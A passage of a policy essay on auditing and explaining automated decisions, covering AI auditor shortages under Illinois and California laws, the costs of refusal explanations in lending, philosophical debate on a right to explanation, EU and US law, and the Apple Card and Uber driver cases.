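The technology trade association NetChoice made this shortage its main objection to the Illinois law. In its testimony to legislators, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it argued that neither companies nor auditors could feasibly meet the requirement. In a later letter asking the governor to veto the bill, NetChoice (2026) wrote that the necessary auditing standards, certifying bodies and methods "simply do not exist".

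Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, praise the Illinois law but write that it describes "a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to be competent in frontier AI safety, but it doesn't require a licence or create a body that could discipline a bad auditor. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows stated rules, but they haven't yet combined this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance.

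Malackowski and Malackowski add that many of these laboratories have research relationships with developers, which they say the law forbids. In fact, it forbids a shared financial interest, so a laboratory that takes no money from a developer might still qualify. (Both men helped found a company that sells AI assurance, and would benefit from a new profession.)

They also point out that auditing professions have often developed after people began to demand independent checks. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in Chicago in 1894, when electricity was causing fires and buyers had only the manufacturers' word that products were safe. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 similarly helped create the modern profession of company auditing. On this view, a complete profession might never develop unless audits are required first.

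NetChoice's objection would be strongest against a law that suddenly required thousands of audits. The Illinois law requires audits of only a few very large developers and gives them time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to find auditors, both supported the bill. The first audits may well be expensive and uneven, but NetChoice's description of the mandate as "impossible" seems too strong.

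Europe may not have enough qualified auditors. In 2021, Renda and colleagues found qualified notified bodies "in extremely short supply" and expected the cost of training and equipment to keep small ones out of the market at first. Public authorities need many of the same experts, and EU member states told the Commission that they had trouble competing with private employers for people who could supervise AI.

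One way to increase the supply of audits is to combine teams. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and a firm called AIUC, which pairs an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Another way is to pay for training and new evaluators with public money. Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests government or pooled funding, which would also make evaluators less dependent on any one developer.

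### Industry objections in California

Several California bills included compulsory audits that were later removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says these included earlier versions of the state's laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots. To explain the removals, the committee quotes a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill that created the register of auditors. In the letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be professionally certified, follow clear standards, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal penalties for misconduct.

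This is an objection to unqualified auditors more than to audits. The final version of AB 1405 partly addresses it with rules on auditors' conduct and removal from the register, but doesn't create the certification the groups wanted.

The Chamber objected to SB 813 on different grounds. The bill then still included a seven-member commission, and the Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough to write safety standards for AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. It also argued that the bill left unclear whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedures for making regulations.

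TechNet objected that California would add to a "patchwork" of state rules. Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, and California was negotiating separate audit requirements in two chatbot bills. A developer might have to satisfy several incompatible definitions of good practice without making its AI any safer. This could be expensive, especially for small firms, though TechNet gave the committee no estimate. States could avoid much of the duplication by accepting one another's audits, but only if they agreed on what an audit must cover.

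### The cost of explaining decisions individually

Individual explanations also cost money, but their total cost rises with the number of decisions. Software can fill in a standard refusal notice for almost nothing, so most of the expense comes from answering people who dispute it. Suppose a lender refuses 40 per cent of applicants, one in twenty of them asks for a fuller account, and an employee spends half an hour on each request at €32 an hour. Answering these requests then costs an average of €0.32 per decision.

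On these invented assumptions, a lender making 20,000 decisions a year would pay €6,400 for individual explanations, compared with €300,000 for records and audits. A lender making 5 million would pay €1.6 million for explanations, more than five times the cost of records and audits. The two costs are equal at about 940,000 decisions a year, so small lenders have a financial reason to prefer explanations and large lenders have one to prefer audits.

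More thorough explanations could cost much more. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations of language models, for example, cost about $1 to $2 each. A similar investigation for each of the 2 million people the large lender refuses would cost $2 million to $4 million a year.

There is no good public data to replace these assumptions. US lenders have sent refusal notices for decades and presumably know how many people dispute them and how long their staff spend replying.

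## What a person affected by a decision still needs

A lender that stopped explaining its refusals and spent the money on audits might make better decisions on average. But some mistakes affect one applicant at a time, and often only that applicant can recognise them.

### A debt that belongs to someone else

Suppose instead that the lender refused the applicant because her credit bureau had confused her with a woman of the same name and put the other woman's unpaid debt of €6,000 on her file. With the debt, the model estimated her risk of default at 53 per cent, above the cut-off of 50. Without it, the estimate would have been 41 per cent and she would have got the loan.

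An audit of how the lender treats different groups will not reveal loans refused because of errors in credit files. With accurate data, the lender might approve 60 per cent of men and 57 per cent of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.95. If errors lead it to refuse one in every hundred of the men and women it would have approved, the rates fall to 59.4 and 56.4 per cent, but the ratio is still 0.95. Repayment data won't reveal the mistakes either, because the lender has none for people it refused.

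An examiner who traced this decision might also find nothing wrong. The log matches the credit report, and the stored model gives 53 per cent again, but the debt on the report isn't hers. The examiner could ask a sample of applicants to check their files, which would show how common such errors are but correct them only for the people in the sample.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cites a 2013 finding by the Federal Trade Commission that 5 per cent of American consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. At that rate, a lender with 250,000 applications a year would judge 12,500 people on such a report, though it would approve many of them anyway. An applicant refused because of a debt wrongly listed on her credit report could quickly spot the error if the refusal notice named the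 debt.

### The moral case for giving reasons

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, her term for a person's ability to influence the rules that govern her, to plan her life around them, and to challenge decision-makers who apply them wrongly or unfairly. She argues that an interest supports a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden is tolerable. She limits the argument to institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. For example, most people who want to buy a home cannot opt out of credit scoring.

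She answers those who think audits are enough with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency. Behm never got an explanation, but he could act on the evidence of his score.

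Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have a father who is a lawyer. A woman who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful sign. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer used the score.

Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain their rules in general terms, say why they have them, and provide experts who help people for free, as caseworkers do for welfare claimants. She thinks a detailed account of every decision would cost too much. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly throughout the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without learning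 exactly how the system had handled their case.

This worked because the rule itself was at fault. The lender may have refused the loan applicant under a sensible rule, so she also needs to see the data the lender applied it to. And she needs somewhere to take her complaint. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation is useless without an appeals process, but adds that an appeals process is no use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

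The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in 2019 that individual rights and oversight of whole systems support each other. Regulators who work closely with companies may become too friendly with them, and people who can demand information and contest decisions provide an outside check. Oversight also makes individual rights more useful, because one person can't see how a company treats everyone else or test whether its explanation is true.

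### Good decisions and a remedy instead

Several philosophers think institutions owe people good decisions and a way to correct bad ones, but not necessarily reasons. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that explanations often can't give people what they want from them. If a lender tells an applicant that her short loan history counted against her, she may still want to know why it matters. It could be a sign of how responsibly she uses credit, or just correlate with having less money, which would be a less fair basis for refusing her. An automated system has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor recommends judging such systems by their outcomes but leaves open how well this would protect individual autonomy.

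This is a good argument against treating a model like a bank manager. But the people who designed the lender's system presumably had reasons for their choices. Taylor notes that companies often keep those reasons secret too, but a regulator could require the lender to disclose the main ones.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about one person. They consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. Judging by the figure for credit reports, these cases may be less rare in lending than elsewhere, although an error in a file doesn't always change the decision.

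A short list of reasons shows the applicant which entries in her data to check first. A critic could also say that she needs only the data, since she would recognise the false debt without any explanation. She would if she read the right line, but a model with several hundred variables may draw on a very long file.

An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and someone can check it. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go, as they might when choosing a chief executive. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't justify a general right to "thick" explanations, though legality, fairness or trust sometimes can. Their argument is stronger against requiring a full account of a model's workings than against requiring the lender to tell an applicant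 that it counted a €6,000 debt.

A remedy without reasons would probably fail this applicant. If the lender gave her no reason but promised that a loan officer would review her application, the officer would see the same credit report and refuse her again. She might get a different result if the officer asked about the debt, but then she would have learned the reason.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, also challenges the focus on outcomes, arguing that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions if people use it badly. In one experiment, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own. With advice from an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, largely because they usually kept their first answer when the system's answer differed. In another experiment, recruiters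 did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, because they put in less effort.

These experiments show that an auditor should test the decisions people make with a system as well as the system's output. They don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman accepts that current ones usually don't give people what they need to rely on a system sensibly. He recommends giving AI a supporting role, so that a human can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For example, the loan model could flag an application as risky, and an officer could check the debts and give her own reasons. The lender would have to spend more on staff, which is why the head of credit risk in the example rejected a similar proposal.

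### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to access their personal data and, for these automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

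The word "solely" gave companies a possible loophole, because a credit bureau could say that it only calculates scores and leaves the decisions to lenders. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract.

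The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment had been reached, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

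The judges held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. The ruling goes well beyond the limited right to general information that Wachter and colleagues found in the law's binding text in 2017.

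She also wanted to check that the explanation was true. A court-appointed expert had proposed giving her the formula, her own values, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. This procedure resembles the use of a trusted third party that Wachter and colleagues had recommended, and it lets an official compare the company's account with the underlying facts.

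Both rulings depend on Article 22, so they offer less to people whose case a human has genuinely considered. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for credit scoring, and applies when a deployer bases a significant decision on a system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and it doesn't entitle her to a new decision. In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) see both innovative potential and structural weaknesses in the article.

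It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The article was due to apply from August 2026, and the EU did not include it among the duties on providers and deployers that it postponed to December 2027. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that the postponement covers it too.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American credit law gives less information about how a system works, but it connects the reasons for a refusal to a correction procedure. A lender that turns down an applicant because of a credit report must tell her the specific reasons and which bureau supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. This is close to what the applicant with someone else's debt on her file needs, but it doesn't always work well. The New York State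 Department of Financial Services quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who describes getting errors fixed as "slow to the point of tortuous".

Unlike people refused credit, job applicants in the United States have no general right to be told why they were rejected. Employers normally have to justify a hiring practice only once there is evidence of discrimination, such as a troubling statistical pattern. Vredenburgh argues that this difference is justified because one refusal of credit usually matters more than one employer's rejection.

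### The Apple Card investigation

In August 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, and Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. That November, an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. The entrepreneur said that a customer service agent could not explain his wife's lower limit. The bank required new customers to wait six months before they could get a higher limit.

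The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, met both companies and interviewed people who had complained. They also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a statistical method that can compare women and men with similar finances.

The investigators found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the bank had no policy that investigators could find of giving women lower limits. When the department asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained, the bank could name lawful factors in each case, such as income, debts, credit score and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit histories often differed, for example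 because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The department still criticised how the bank had treated its customers. Federal law requires lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit, so the bank had no legal duty to tell these women why theirs were low. But it knew the reasons, and the department thought that sharing them could have reduced the confusion. The department also criticised the six-month wait, which the bank abolished within days of the first complaints. The bank also raised the limits of the two women in the best-known cases to match their husbands'. It may have decided that the original limits were too low, or it may have wanted to end the bad publicity.

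Only an investigator with access to all the applications could have settled whether the bank discriminated against women. But the investigation took about 16 months, and a customer with a low credit limit would have benefited from an answer on the first day.

The department also warned against reading too much into its finding. Lenders may lawfully consider credit history, but past discrimination has affected who has a good one. A comparison of women and men with equivalent credit characteristics leaves that effect out.

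In June 2020, Apple and the bank began inviting some refused applicants to a programme that set out steps to approval, such as paying bills on time and reducing card debt. By the department's March 2021 report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got the card. The department doesn't compare them with similar people outside the programme, so some might have qualified anyway. But given the enrolment, many people seem to want to know what they can do next, which an audit can't tell them.

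### How drivers used their access rights

Individual requests can sometimes uncover how a whole system works. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR to demand their data and an explanation of automated decisions about them, with support from a British drivers' union and the group Worker Info Exchange. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in April 2023.

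Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. Uber and Ola also had to explain how their software allocated rides and set fares. Ola, for example, had to give drivers information about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it kept on them. Both companies had cited trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a sufficient reason to withhold the information.

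An ordinary audit might have measured how often the fraud software was wrong without checking whether the human reviewers did anything. The drivers had a reason to ask about the reviewers because they had lost their income. Their cases also show the limits of individual rights. The drivers needed organised support and nearly three years to get this ruling. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the ruling.

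The EU may narrow the rights that the drivers used. The Digital Omnibus that changed the AI Act in July 2026 did not affect them, but a separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The European Commission's November 2025 draft would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might argue that this covers a driver who wants evidence for an employment dispute. According to Turki (2026), *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, a study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

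The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. So these changes are not yet law, and the final text may differ considerably from the Commission's draft.

### Combining explanations with audits

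Lawmakers can combine individual explanations with documentation and audits. One design would give the affected person a short explanation and a right to correction, give the auditor the full records, and let groups of people ask for an audit.

For the refused loan, the applicant's notice could fit on one page. It would contain:

- the two or three facts that counted most against her, with the value the lender used for each and where it came from;
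- a realistic change that would have led to approval;
- instructions for correcting an error, and the date by which the lender must reply.

The notice would list a debt of €6,000 and name the bureau that reported it. Once the applicant had shown that the debt wasn't hers, the lender would run the corrected file through the same version of the model, get 41 per cent and offer her the loan. It would also tell the bureau about the error, so that the next lender didn't repeat it.

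An auditor can make such notices more trustworthy. An applicant cannot test whether the debt cited in a refusal notice caused the refusal, but an auditor with the logs and the model can sample notices, change the facts they list, and see whether the decisions change. If many decisions stay the same, the lender's explanations are misleading. These checks address much of the concern that a company will write explanations in its own interest.

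Complaints can also help auditors find errors. Suppose the lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 5,000 of them dispute the decision, and the lender reverses 500 refusals because of errors in the data. Recent immigrants make up 5 per cent of applicants, so if errors affected everyone equally, immigrants would account for about 25 of the 500 reversals. If they account for 60, something is probably wrong with the data on immigrants, even if nobody has thought to test for it. Auditors could have found the missing foreign references in the earlier version of the example this way.

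A regulator would need to see these numbers, and someone would need the power to make it act on them. Britain's "super-complaint" procedure could serve as a model. Designated consumer organisations can submit a complaint about a feature of a market that harms consumers, and the competition authority must publish a response within 90 days. For AI systems, a union or consumer group could present a set of similar cases, and the regulator would have to order an audit or explain why not. European data protection law already lets non-profit organisations complain on behalf of individuals who authorise them, but the authority doesn't have to audit the whole system in response.

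A complaint should be enough to start an audit but not to prove a fault. The Apple Card complaints were worth investigating even though the main allegation turned out to be wrong. Competitors or campaigners might organise weak complaints to burden a company, so the regulator would need the power to reject them, giving a published reason.

Underreporting is harder to solve. People who don't speak the language well, fear the authorities or have no time may never complain, and they may be the ones a system treats worst. New York City received few complaints about hiring tools partly because its hotline sent callers to the wrong place. Regulators therefore can't assume that a system works well because nobody has complained about it, and they would still need to audit some of these systems.
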